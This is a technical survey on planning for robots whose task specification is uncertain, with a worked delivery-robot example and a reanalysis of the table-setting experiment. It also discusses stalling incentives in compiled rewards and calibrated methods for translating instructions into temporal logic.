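The last three rows are terminal, and their rewards are the scores under expected satisfaction. For instance, visiting W2 without W1 scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under maximum coverage, the three rewards would be 2, 0 and −2.

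The planner then combines this joint automaton with the environment to form a product MDP, in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. When the agent acts, the environment changes according to its transition probabilities, and the propositions that are true in its new state determine the automaton's next state. The reward depends only on the current state of the product MDP, so the agent needs no other memory.

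An episode ends when every candidate has reached a terminal state, even if a prohibition is still in force. The delivery robot's episode ends at the handover, so using corridor c on the way back does not affect its reward. A designer who wants the prohibition to cover the return trip has to extend the episode or add the return to the task.

### How the automaton grows

In the worst case, the joint automaton grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Ten candidates with four states each have 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million. Breadth-first search doesn't reduce this number if every combination can occur. If each of 20 candidates requires a visit to a different room, the robot can have visited any subset of the rooms, so the joint automaton needs 2²⁰ states, also more than a million.

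Candidates inferred from the same demonstrations usually share many clauses, so one event often affects several candidates at once. The automata for the three delivery candidates have two, three and four states, which gives 24 combinations, but only six can occur. Before the handover, the robot has either entered the corridor, scanned the parcel without entering the corridor, or done neither. Delivering the parcel leads to a different terminal state in each case. Entering the corridor violates both candidates 2 and 3, so the planner no longer needs to record whether the robot has scanned the parcel. For the same reason, the joint automaton for the 25 table-setting candidates had only 3,025 states.

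### Using one step to update every automaton state

A simple Q-learning agent must try each action in every state of the product MDP. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a way to learn more from each step. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards, and the joint automaton is an example. The environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the automaton's state, and the agent knows the automaton's rules. After one real step, the agent can therefore work out the next automaton state and reward for every possible current automaton state, and update its value estimates for all of them.

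If the delivery robot takes the long route and hands over an unscanned parcel, its reward is 0.55 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.70. The same handover would have earned 1.0 if the robot had already scanned the parcel and 0.10 if it had already entered the corridor, so one delivery provides information about three situations.

In an example from *Reward Machines*, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. If it reaches the office without coffee, an ordinary learner learns only that going there is a poor way to get coffee. With the extra updates, the robot also learns how to get to the office once it has the coffee. Q-learning with these updates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The updates require more computation per step, but that is usually easier to provide than more time on a real robot.

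### Undecided formulas and stalling

The original criteria and the compiled rewards treat unfinished tasks differently. Under the criteria, any trace that doesn't satisfy a formula scores −1 for it. In the compiled version, the reward stays at 0 until every candidate formula has reached a terminal state. Shah and colleagues keep this rule in their later work on interactive training. The problem described next is derived from these definitions, not from experiments.

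Suppose a robot should visit exactly one of three rooms. Each candidate formula requires a different room and forbids the other two, and the candidates have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Visiting only the first room scores 0.40 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.2, and visiting only the second or third scores −0.3 or −0.5. If the robot stays in the hallway forever, all three candidates remain undecided and it scores 0. The optimal policy for the compiled MDP is therefore never to enter a room, which is certain to fail, even though visiting only the first room would succeed with probability 0.4.

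More generally, a plan that always finishes has a negative average score if its chance of satisfying the true formula is below 0.5. An agent that can stall will therefore do so whenever every way of finishing is more likely to be wrong than right. Discounting future rewards strengthens the incentive to stall. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Shah and colleagues used in their toy world, delaying a score of −0.2 by ten steps raises it to about −0.12.

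The most-likely criterion avoids the problem in this example because it compiles only the first candidate, so visiting the first room scores 1. The flaw could not appear in Shah and colleagues' four synthetic cases because the best finished run in each has a positive score.

Even an agent that never stalls on purpose can choose the wrong plan if the episode simply stops at the deadline with candidates still undecided. In the delivery example, a late parcel should score −1, but in the compiled version it would score 0:

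| Plan | Score if a late parcel counts as −1 | Score if a late parcel counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Long route | 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 |
| Long route with scan | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

With the original scores, the robot takes the long route without scanning, but with the compiled scores it scans, which lowers its chance of satisfying the true formula from 0.68 to 0.60.

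The designer can fix this by building the deadline into the product MDP with a step counter in each state. When time runs out, the planner marks every unfinished achievement as false and every unbroken prohibition as satisfied, then calculates the reward. Staying in the hallway then scores −1, so the robot visits the first room. The delivery scores are also correct again. The counter enlarges the product MDP by a factor of up to the number of time steps.

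A simpler repair is to add 1 to each terminal reward and divide by 2. The three rooms then score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, all better than the 0 for stalling. However, this isn't enough if some candidates can stay undecided forever. Suppose "visit the office" has probability 0.6, "visit the lab" has probability 0.4, and the lab is locked. Visiting the office satisfies the first candidate, but the second never reaches a terminal state, so the robot gets no reward for the visit. With a deadline, the second candidate fails when time runs out, and the robot is rewarded for satisfying the first.

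### Computing the achievable vectors

Compilation builds the belief into the rewards, so the agent has to plan again whenever its belief changes. Etessami and colleagues offer an alternative, which is to characterize all the satisfaction vectors that some policy can achieve and then choose among them. Their linear program uses the same flow constraints as the one for minimax regret. The achievable vectors form a convex set with flat sides, and several of the criteria simply maximize a weighted sum over this set:

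| Criterion | Weights for candidates 1, 2 and 3 | Best delivery plan |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1, 0, 0 | Short route |
| Expected satisfaction | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | Long route |
| Maximum coverage | 1, 1, 1 | Long route with scan |
| Published "chance constrained" criterion, δ = 0.2 | 0.55, 0.30, 0 | Long route |

A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, and a deterministic policy can achieve any corner. Randomization may be necessary if the designer instead sets a minimum for each entry. For example, the delivery robot can satisfy the candidates with probabilities of at least 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the long route with a scan and the long route without one. No mix of the three plans can raise the last minimum to 0.4 while keeping the other two at 0.7.

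Computing every corner isn't always practical. Etessami and colleagues construct a family of MDPs in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with only two goals. They also show how to compute an approximate list in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. For every achievable vector, the list contains a vector that, when multiplied by 1 + ε, is at least as large in every entry. For any belief, the best policy on the list therefore achieves at least 1/(1 + ε) of the maximum expected satisfaction. If ε is 0.05 and the maximum is 0.68, the agent is guaranteed about 0.65.

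Such a list is useful when the belief is likely to change, because the agent can switch to another policy in the list without solving the MDP again. Unlike Q-learning, the linear program needs the environment's transition probabilities. Both methods need some version of the joint automaton, so neither removes the exponential growth.

### Satisfying every candidate with certainty

Before comparing the candidate formulas' probabilities, the planner can check whether one policy satisfies every candidate with probability 1. This is the same as satisfying their conjunction with probability 1. A run fails the conjunction only if it fails at least one candidate, so the probability of failing the conjunction is at most the sum of the probabilities of failing each candidate. If those are all zero, the probability of failing the conjunction is also zero.

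The equivalence does not hold at lower probabilities. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two incompatible goals satisfies each with probability 0.5 but never satisfies both.

Etessami and colleagues show that a planner can answer questions about probability 1 without linear programming. For a conjunction of finite tasks, the planner deletes every state of the product MDP from which success is impossible, then every action that might lead to a deleted state. Deleting an action may cut off other states from success, so the planner repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, a suitable policy exists. In the delivery example without a deadline, this procedure removes entering the corridor and handing over an unscanned parcel, and leaves the long route with a scan. The planner only needs to know which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities.

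### When the environment is unknown instead

A different line of research keeps the task fixed and makes the environment uncertain. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) studies a finite set of MDPs that share states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities. The agent doesn't know which MDP it is in and needs a single policy that works well in all of them. The paper's example is a medical treatment that must work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart.

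Planning for several possible environments resembles planning for a belief over formulas, since in both cases one item on a finite list is the true one. However, the distribution of runs a policy produces depends on the environment, but not on which formula is true. Success in every environment is therefore not a conjunction of events within one MDP, and planning is harder. Raskin and Sankur prove that deciding whether a policy can reach a goal with given probabilities in two environments is NP-hard, even when the only loops are at final states. For absorbing goals in a single MDP, Etessami and colleagues' linear program solves the corresponding problem in polynomial time.

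The two problems also differ when the goal is to succeed with probability 1. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) shows that the multi-environment problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of environments is unlimited, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP. It takes polynomial time if the number is fixed.

An agent with several possible environments can learn which one it is in by acting. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doven et al., 2025) illustrates this with a deck of cards that is missing one card. The agent can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before guessing which card is missing. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, it guesses correctly with probability 1. If the deck instead has an extra copy of one card, the agent can guess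 the card it has seen most often. With enough draws, its chance of being right gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

Doors and lifts respond to the delivery robot in the same way whichever formula is true. But if a person might object when the robot enters the corridor, the environment's response depends on the true formula. The robot then has to plan for several possible environments, and the linear program for a single MDP is no longer enough.

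*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also assumes one known LTL formula and an unknown environment. Its agent keeps a belief over the environment's dynamics and plans by simulating possible futures. This led to fewer violations during training than learning without a model.

### Policies that take a formula as input

An agent that compiles a belief and learns by trial and error must retrain for each new set of candidate formulas. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training a single neural network on many tasks, with the formula as an input, so that it can follow a new formula without further training.

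*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, StructLTL. It still builds an automaton for the new formula, but the policy needs no retraining. StructLTL searches the automaton for routes that satisfy the formula and describes each step by what the agent must make true and what it must avoid. A learned value function estimates which route is most likely to succeed, and the policy follows that route, taking later steps into account as it acts.

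StructLTL was trained on sequences of at most two steps, but it still had high success rates on some much longer sequences, in tests of up to 12 steps. In another experiment, Jackermeier and colleagues trained it on conditions that combined at most two propositions and tested it on six tasks that combined three. Its success rates ranged from 77 to 97 percent, compared with 4 to 78 percent for DeepLTL, an earlier method.

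Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compared five earlier methods on familiar formulas, drawn from the training distribution, and on unseen ones. These are the results for a simulated robot that moved between coloured zones:

| Method | Success on familiar formulas | Success on unseen formulas | Violations on unseen formulas | Ran out of time on unseen formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
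| LTL2Action | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepLTL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

GenZ-LTL is the only one of the five that treats safety rules as hard constraints during learning. It also considers only one subgoal at a time, which can be a serious weakness. Jackermeier and colleagues tested it in a world where entering a purple zone made all the green zones disappear. On three tasks that required the agent to plan for this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49 to 65 percent of runs and StructLTL in 92 to 94 percent. Each group's method did best in that group's own tests, so the rankings are less informative than the large differences between tasks.

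Similar methods are being applied to more complex robots. *Logic-VLA* (2026) takes a model that maps images and language to robot actions and trains it to follow STL formulas as well, using example runs that satisfy and violate them. It is designed for new formulas from the same distribution as its training formulas. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) learns simple behaviours from demonstrations and combines them to follow LTL instructions that were not in the data.

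These policies follow one formula at a time, so an agent with a belief over several formulas still needs a criterion. It could score each group of candidates by multiplying the group's combined probability by the network's estimate of the agent's chance of satisfying their conjunction. With accurate estimates, the delivery robot would aim to satisfy candidates 1 and 2 and take the long route, which scores 0.68. If the network estimated the chance of satisfying both at 0.70 instead of 0.80, the score would fall to 0.595, below the 0.60 for all three candidates, and the robot would scan. Conjunctions of several candidates also tend to be longer than the training formulas, and Guo and colleagues found that most of the methods did worse as formulas became longer.

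## The table-setting experiment

Setting a dinner table is the only real-world task on which researchers have compared several of these criteria. In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) first trained a robot to set the table using expected satisfaction alone. The version that Shah and colleagues published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2020 adds the most-likely criterion and their "chance constrained" criterion at two risk levels.

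### The task and the belief

The demonstrations came from Shah, Kamath and colleagues, who recorded six people setting a table a total of 71 times. A motion-capture system tracked the people's wrists and eight objects: a mug, a glass, three pieces of cutlery and three dishes that form a stack. People had to keep their wrists clear of a centerpiece and put down the dinner plate before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. They could put down the other five objects at any point.

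For planning, Shah and colleagues used the belief learned from 30 demonstrations, because it left the most uncertainty about the true formula. Its 25 candidate formulas are on average 85 percent similar to the true one. The similarity of two formulas is the number of clauses they share divided by the number that appear in either. If the true formula had ten clauses, a candidate with nine of them and one extra clause would have a similarity of 9/11, or 82 percent.

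Shah and Shah list probabilities of 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20 in their poster, apparently for the four most likely candidates. That would leave 0.06 for the other 21.

The learning program of Shah, Kamath and colleagues estimates the probabilities by drawing 10,000 samples from the space of possible formulas, favoring those that are more probable given the demonstrations. A candidate's estimated probability is roughly its share of the samples, so a formula whose true probability is very small may be missing from the list.

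### Training the robot

At each step, the robot chooses which object to place next. In simulation, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so setting the whole table takes ten attempts on average. A failed attempt wastes time but doesn't change the order in which the robot places the objects, and there is no deadline.

The robot learned by Q-learning and chose a random action 30 percent of the time during training. Shah and colleagues found that the robot learned faster, and its results varied less between training runs, when it updated its estimates for every automaton state after each step rather than only the current one.

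The learned softmax policy chooses actions at random but strongly favors those with higher estimated values. When several objects are equally good choices, the robot picks each about equally often, so it sets the table in many orders. Shah and colleagues ran the policy on a UR-10 robot arm with preprogrammed movements for picking up and placing each object. If something hid an object from view, the robot placed the others first and then waited for the hidden one to reappear.

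### Results

The 2020 comparison ran each setting 20 times on the robot and 20,000 times in simulation. A violation is a run that breaks the true ordering.

| Criterion | Candidates kept | Automaton states | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 |
| "Chance constrained", δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 |
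| "Chance constrained", δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 |

The most-likely criterion led to a violation in 50.4 percent of the simulated runs, while no other setting did in more than 0.07 percent. The robot runs are consistent with this but are much weaker evidence, because a policy that caused a violation in 10 percent of runs would still have a 12 percent chance of completing 20 runs without one.

A 2020 MIT News article about the project, *Showing robots how to do your chores*, reports six mistakes in 20,000 simulated attempts, a figure that matches none of the four settings. It also reports that the robot made no mistakes in the real-world experiments, which is true only if the most-likely runs are excluded.

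### Why the violation rate was one half

A single missing ordering rule would explain the result, and the size of the most likely formula's automaton supports this. Each of the eight objects is either on the table or not, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. A rule that one object must precede another excludes the quarter of these in which the later object is on the table without the earlier one. That leaves 192 states, and adding one state for violations gives 193, the size of the automaton. The most likely formula therefore seems to contain just one ordering rule, while the true formula needs two: dinner plate before small plate, and small plate before bowl.

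Suppose the missing rule is "dinner plate before small plate". The robot can then begin the stack with either plate, and if it chooses evenly among the permitted objects, it will begin with the small plate half the time. This predicts 10,000 violations in 20,000 runs, which is within chance variation of 10,080. If "small plate before bowl" were missing instead, the robot could put the bowl down before either plate, and the predicted violation rate would be three quarters.

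On this reading, the robot learned to follow its formula correctly, but the formula was wrong, so more training wouldn't have helped. The formula's probability of 0.28 also wasn't a good guide to the robot's success rate, because the robot satisfied the true formula by luck in the other half of its runs.

### Risk, variety and computation

Shah and colleagues describe the choice of criterion as a trade-off among the risk of breaking the true rule, the variety of orders the robot can use and the amount of computation. Keeping more candidate rules lowers the risk because the true rule is more likely to be among them. But each added candidate can only reduce the number of orders that satisfy the whole set, and it usually makes the automaton larger.

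The most-likely policy is at one end of this trade-off. It had the smallest automaton and used 10,215 different orders in simulation. Only 6,720 orders are valid, so at least 3,495 of those it used were invalid. A formula with a single ordering rule allows 20,160 orders, three times as many as the true formula. Much of the policy's apparent variety therefore came from making the same mistake in different orders. A fair measure of variety would count only valid orders.

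Keeping only a few candidates reduces the computation needed for planning. Combined with the 256 states of the table, the automaton for δ = 0.1 gives a planning problem with up to 114,944 states, about 15 percent as many as for all 25 candidates. For δ = 0.3, the maximum is 90,368. Since both settings had almost no violations, keeping a few candidates seems worthwhile when the full problem is too large to solve, though in this experiment the full problem was small enough to solve.

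MIT News reports that designers might limit the possibility of failure in safety-critical tasks and allow the robot more flexibility when failures matter less. That is sensible in general, but this experiment gives little reason to choose the most-likely criterion even for a low-stakes task. Keeping three formulas instead of one removed nearly all the violations and less than doubled the number of automaton states.

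### Doing well without the true formula

According to Shah and colleagues, the true formula was the fourth most likely. At δ = 0.3, the planner kept three formulas with a combined probability of 0.74 (0.28 + 0.23 + 0.23), so it apparently dropped the true one. The robot still satisfied the true formula in all but 13 of 20,000 runs.

The robot can set the table correctly even if no single candidate contains exactly the right set of rules, because its success depends on which rules it follows. Suppose one kept candidate contains "small plate before bowl" and another contains "dinner plate before small plate". Neither is the true formula, but a run that satisfies both puts the whole stack down in the right order. Unnecessary rules, such as "fork before spoon", do no harm here as long as they don't contradict the true formula.

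If the true formula was absent, the kept formulas must have combined in some such way. The most likely formula allowed violations in half of the runs, so the other two, which had a combined probability of 0.46, must have supplied the missing rule. If both contained the rule, breaking it would lower a run's score by more than satisfying the most likely formula alone could justify. The robot could satisfy all three formulas anyway.

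For the same reason, the true formula's rank is a poor measure of how well a belief guides a planner. A belief could rank the true formula second and still mislead the planner if the other candidates contradicted it. A belief could also omit the true formula without doing harm if its candidates together contained all of the true formula's rules. The 85 percent similarity score is more informative because it reflects how many clauses the candidates share with the true formula, but it penalizes missing and unnecessary rules equally.

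The true formula's rank is in some doubt. Shah and Shah say in their poster that the true constraints were the third most likely specification. If that is right, the planner kept the true formula at δ = 0.3, and its success there needs no special explanation. The poster labels the candidates with probabilities 0.23 and 0.20 both as φ₃, so a numbering error may explain the difference. At δ = 0.1, the planner kept four candidates, which would include the true formula under either ranking.

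### Violation counts that are too close to rank

The difference between three violations for expected satisfaction and five for δ = 0.1 is too small to show which criterion is better. If the two policies had the same violation rate, eight violations would split at least this unevenly about 73 percent of the time. The difference between three and 13 is less likely to be chance, since two policies with equal rates would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time.

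Even that gap may not be due to the criteria. In the 2019 version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues report that the robot satisfied all 25 candidates at once. The true formula was one of them, so an optimal policy under expected satisfaction would never violate it. The three violations must have come from how the robot learned or chose its actions.

Random choice alone is unlikely to explain the remaining violations. With the softmax setting that Shah and colleagues used to evaluate learning in 2019, an action valued just 0.1 below the best one is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. Breaking a rule shared by candidates with half of the total probability would lower a run's final score by 1, so a robot with accurate value estimates would almost never do it. If the 2020 runs used a similar setting, the violations probably came from inaccurate estimates in situations the robot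 had rarely met in training. Another round of training might change the order of the three successful settings.

### What the experiment did not test

One plan could satisfy all 25 candidates, so this task is an easy case in which the choice of criterion makes little difference. The experiment didn't test maximum coverage or minimax regret, but both would have accepted the same plan as expected satisfaction. The experiment compares planning for one candidate with planning for several compatible ones. It can't show which criterion to use when satisfying one candidate means violating another, as in the delivery example.

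The experiment also doesn't test the risk levels. At δ = 0.3, the designer accepts up to a 30 percent chance of failure, but the observed failure rate was 0.065 percent. All 20,000 runs had the same true formula and used the same belief, so they measure how well one policy does on one task. They give very little evidence about how often the planner drops a rule that matters, so the low rate doesn't show that the criterion is safer than it needs to be. To test δ, researchers would need to count failures across many tasks with different true formulas.

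Such a test seems feasible. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah later ran simulations with 200 different true formulas at each of six training lengths, in a world where a robot visits some places and avoids others. They compared ways of learning a belief and used expected satisfaction for planning in every run.

The true formula was also among the 25 candidates. If every candidate had lacked the rule about the two plates, no criterion would have given the robot a reason to follow it, and all four policies might have broken it about half the time. The row for the most-likely criterion shows roughly what those results would look like.

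Finally, the experiment counted every violation equally. Setting a bowl down before the plates that belong under it may mean taking the stack apart, while a small plate placed too early might be easy to move. The results don't show how the criteria would compare if some mistakes were much worse than others, or if the robot had to weigh a possible mistake against leaving the table unfinished.

### Later evidence

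No later experiment appears to compare these criteria, although one may exist that uses different names for them. Research on learning the formulas has continued, but it usually addresses a different question. Fahim and colleagues, for example, judge their learned formulas by how closely they match the true ones.

A user study by Shah, Wadhwania and Shah comes closest to a second test. In it, 27 people taught a robot to set a table with five objects. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's attempts. The robot then set the table three more times, using expected satisfaction, and made no mistakes for any participant.

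The most likely formula matched the true one for only 16 of the 27 people. It differed by one clause for six of the others and by more for the remaining five. A planner that used only the most likely formula would therefore have had the wrong one in 11 cases. Some of these errors may have been harmless extra rules, and the study didn't run that planner, so we don't know how many tables it would have set incorrectly. The results do show again that a robot can set the table correctly when its most likely formula is wrong.

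## Asking, abstaining and learning while acting

The decision criteria rank plans for an agent that has to act on the belief it already holds. Many agents can instead ask what the human wants, decline the task, or look for evidence while acting.

### The value of an answer

Suppose the delivery robot can ask the human which candidate formula is the true one before it sets out, and the human answers correctly. The robot can then follow the best plan for that formula and succeed with an overall probability of 0.88, compared with 0.68 if it takes the long route without asking. Asking can therefore raise the probability of success by up to 0.20, which equals the smallest expected regret among the three plans. The robot still fails in 12 percent of runs because of delays, which asking doesn't prevent.

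A partial answer can provide most of this value. Suppose the robot asks only whether corridor c is off limits. If it isn't, the robot takes the short route. If it is, candidates 2 and 3 have probabilities of two thirds and one third, so the robot should scan, and it succeeds with probability 0.6. Its overall chance of success is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82, so this question is worth 0.14.

If the robot has to wait for an answer, it will be late for some deliveries. Asking is still worthwhile if the robot misses less than 23 percent of the deliveries it would otherwise have made on time, since 0.88 × 0.77 is about 0.68. The delay matters less when the robot repeats the task, because the human's intention stays the same. Over ten deliveries, one answer can produce up to two extra successes. Asking doesn't help if the answer can't change the plan, as when one plan is certain to satisfy every candidate.

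Asking can also make a risk limit achievable. Without more information, no delivery plan keeps the probability of failure below 0.20. A robot that asks first fails with probability 0.12 on average, although that probability is still 0.40 if the answer is candidate 3.

The value of an answer also depends on how bad each failure is. Take a missed delivery as the unit of cost again, with a price L for entering a forbidden corridor and a price S for skipping a required scan:

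| Corridor price L | Scan price S | Lowest expected cost without asking | Expected cost after a full answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the rules matter so little that the robot should hardly ever ask. In the last row, raising S further would not make the answer more valuable, because the robot can always scan instead, at an expected cost of 0.40.

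### Training with a teacher

In Shah and colleagues' work on interactive training, the robot switches between two kinds of plan. When no teacher is available, it plans for its whole belief, using expected satisfaction. When a teacher is watching, it performs the task in a way that, under its belief, is about as likely to be wrong as right, and the teacher says whether the result is acceptable. The robot then updates its belief and can start again.

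For example, the robot that may have to put down a plate before the bowl always places the plate when it works alone. With a teacher present, it places only the bowl, and whether the teacher accepts or objects leaves almost no doubt about whether the plate is required. The planner produces such a run by changing only the rewards. It gives +1 for the uncertain outcome to be shown, 0 for the steps that lead there and −1 for everything else.

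For the delivery robot, the most uncertain run is the short route, which is acceptable with probability 0.55. If the teacher rejects it, the probability of candidate 1, which would have allowed it, falls almost to zero. For a formula with n clauses that agrees with the rejection, the update multiplies the weight by 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ − 1), which is 4/3 for candidate 2 and 8/7 for candidate 3. Their probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30, and the robot should scan from then on. A rejected run does little harm in practice with an empty box, but on a real delivery the robot would be taking a 45 percent chance of breaking the human's rule in order to learn it.

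In simulations, Shah and colleagues compared this loop with giving the robot the same total number of runs, all as correct demonstrations. The robot became about equally confident with both methods, but the loop brought its beliefs closer to the true formula, and this advantage grew with more runs. A rejected run shows something that isn't allowed, which correct demonstrations can't do. Asking the teacher to judge random runs reduced uncertainty more slowly.

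The user study, in which every participant taught the robot to set the table correctly, is weaker evidence for asking. All 27 participants judged the robot's attempts, so no group gave only demonstrations. The method also assumes the teacher never makes a mistake. One wrong verdict would nearly eliminate the true formula, and the robot could recover it only if later verdicts contradicted the other candidates.

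### Declining to act

If nobody is there to ask, the agent may still be able to decline the task. An agent that maximizes expected satisfaction never has a reason to decline, because doing nothing satisfies none of the delivery candidates and so scores zero. Declining makes sense only if some failures are worse than not finishing the task.

Asking is especially valuable when the only safe alternative is to do nothing. Suppose the scanner is broken, L is 1 and S is 10. The expected cost is 1.95 for the short route and 1.40 for the long route, while leaving the parcel at the depot costs 1. The robot should therefore leave it there, as it should whenever S is above about 6.7, where the long route also costs 1. With a full answer, the robot would leave the parcel behind only under candidate 3, and its expected cost would fall to 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.21. The answer is now worth 0.79, far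 more than when the robot could scan.

An agent that receives instructions in ordinary language can decline earlier, before it plans anything. SCP-NL2TL, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes the single formula that a translator produces and either accepts or withholds it. It gives each formula a suspicion score between 0 and 1, the average of two parts:

- For the first part, one language model translates the formula back into English, and another rates how well the result matches the original instruction. It gives separate ratings for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average rating.
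- For the second part, the translator repeats the task five times. The score is 1 minus the share of answers in the largest group of equivalent formulas.

In one example, the translator attached a time window to a whole rule instead of to its second half. Ratings of 95, 70, 40 and 68 out of 100 gave a score of about 0.32 for the first part, and the method withheld the formula. The two parts complement each other because a translator can make the same mistake five times in a row.

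The method accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set using n instructions whose correct formulas they know. They choose the highest threshold at which (accepted wrong formulas + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the error limit. With 200 instructions and a limit of 5 percent, the method may accept at most nine wrong formulas among them. If new instructions resemble these n instructions, the probability that the method accepts a wrong formula is at most α.

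This bound counts all instructions, including those on which the method abstains, so it doesn't show what share of the accepted formulas are wrong. Suppose a translator is wrong 20 percent of the time and the budget is 5 percent. A perfect score would rank every correct formula ahead of every wrong one, so the method could accept the 80 percent that are correct and another 5 percent that are wrong. About 6 percent of the accepted formulas would then be wrong. With an uninformative score, the method would in effect accept formulas at random. It could accept only 25 percent of them, because a fifth of those would be wrong, which is 5 percent of the total. Both scores meet the same guarantee, but with the uninformative one, one in five accepted formulas would give the robot the wrong task.

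The next table compares the method's acceptance rates with these two limits at a budget of 10 percent. SpaTiaL is a temporal logic that can also express spatial relations, such as one object being inside another. The error rates are averages over three difficulty levels.

| Language and translator | Wrong translations | Accepted | Limit with a perfect score | Limit with an uninformative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
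| SpaTiaL, fine-tuned LLaMA | 17% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| STL, GPT-5.2 | 47% | 35% | 63% | 21% |
| LTL, GPT-5.2 | 55% | 0% | 55% | 18% |

The score worked well for the more reliable translator. On STL it was only moderately better than chance, and if the method used its whole budget there, about 29 percent of the accepted formulas would be wrong. On LTL, even the least suspicious group of formulas contained too many errors, so the method declined every instruction. When Wang and colleagues calibrated each difficulty level separately, it could accept some formulas at this budget on the two levels with longer instructions, but none on the level with the shortest. (The shortest instructions were the hardest to translate, mainly because the translator confused operators or misplaced parentheses.)

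The STL tests used six error budgets at each of three difficulty levels. The average rate of accepted errors was within the budget, or within one standard error of it, in all 18 cases. With a more common type of threshold, calibrated to accept enough correct formulas rather than to limit wrong ones, the average rate exceeded the budget in 13 of the 18.

The guarantee is less reliable when the instructions change. The method exceeded a 10 percent budget in four of six tests that used a threshold from a different difficulty level. Wang and colleagues therefore add a filter that withholds unusual instructions before translation, which reduced the number of these tests over budget to one. Even with the filter, two of the three tests with matching difficulty went over budget, so unfamiliar instructions weren't the only problem.

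### Passing doubtful steps to someone else

Sundarsingh and colleagues use calibration to decide when to ask for help. Their program, ConformalNL2LTL, builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step it prompts GPT-4o ten times for the next piece and keeps every answer that is frequent enough. If more than one answer remains, it gives the same prompt to a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that both models support. If there is still more than one, the user chooses among them or, if none is right, stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

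The guarantee also differs from that of SCP-NL2TL, which can satisfy its budget by declining everything. ConformalNL2LTL has to translate at least a chosen share of all instructions correctly, so it pays for a weak translator with more requests for help. Sundarsingh and colleagues ran about 200 test translations for each row of this table:

| Target | Correct | Needed the user | Needed the user with no second model | Correct on unfamiliar tasks | Needed the user on unfamiliar tasks |
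|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the program met its targets within sampling error. The second model saved the user a lot of work. A version that always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer and never asked for help was correct 87.4 percent of the time.

For the unfamiliar tasks, the program was still calibrated on delivery instructions but had to translate instructions about communication, conversation and exploration. It made many more mistakes but asked for help only slightly more often. Most of these mistakes occurred because the right answer was missing from one or both models' lists. Disagreement between answers is therefore a poor warning sign when the models fail to produce the right one.

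The guarantee also assumes that the user picks the right option whenever it is available. That may be optimistic when the options are fragments of a formula, because people judged whole formulas badly in the capture-the-flag study. Showing users a finished run, as the training loop does, requires less of them.

### Why a fixed belief gives no reason to explore

An agent that can't ask may still come across evidence while it works. The planner in the table-setting experiment doesn't use such evidence, because its belief stays fixed during a run. The record of what each candidate still requires does change. After the robot scans the parcel, candidates 2 and 3 have the same remaining requirements, but the probability that the human wanted a scan is still 0.15.

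If a planner assumes that its belief about the specification is fixed, a policy's expected satisfaction depends only on the traces it produces. Under this assumption, a trip made just to learn what the human wants takes time and leaves the belief unchanged. The planner will therefore never choose such a trip, even if it would resolve the uncertainty about what the human wants.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* addresses a different case, in which the formula is known but the environment isn't. The agent updates its belief about the environment after every move. The planner treats that belief as part of the state, along with the agent's surroundings and its progress on the formula, so an action can be worth taking for what it reveals about the environment.

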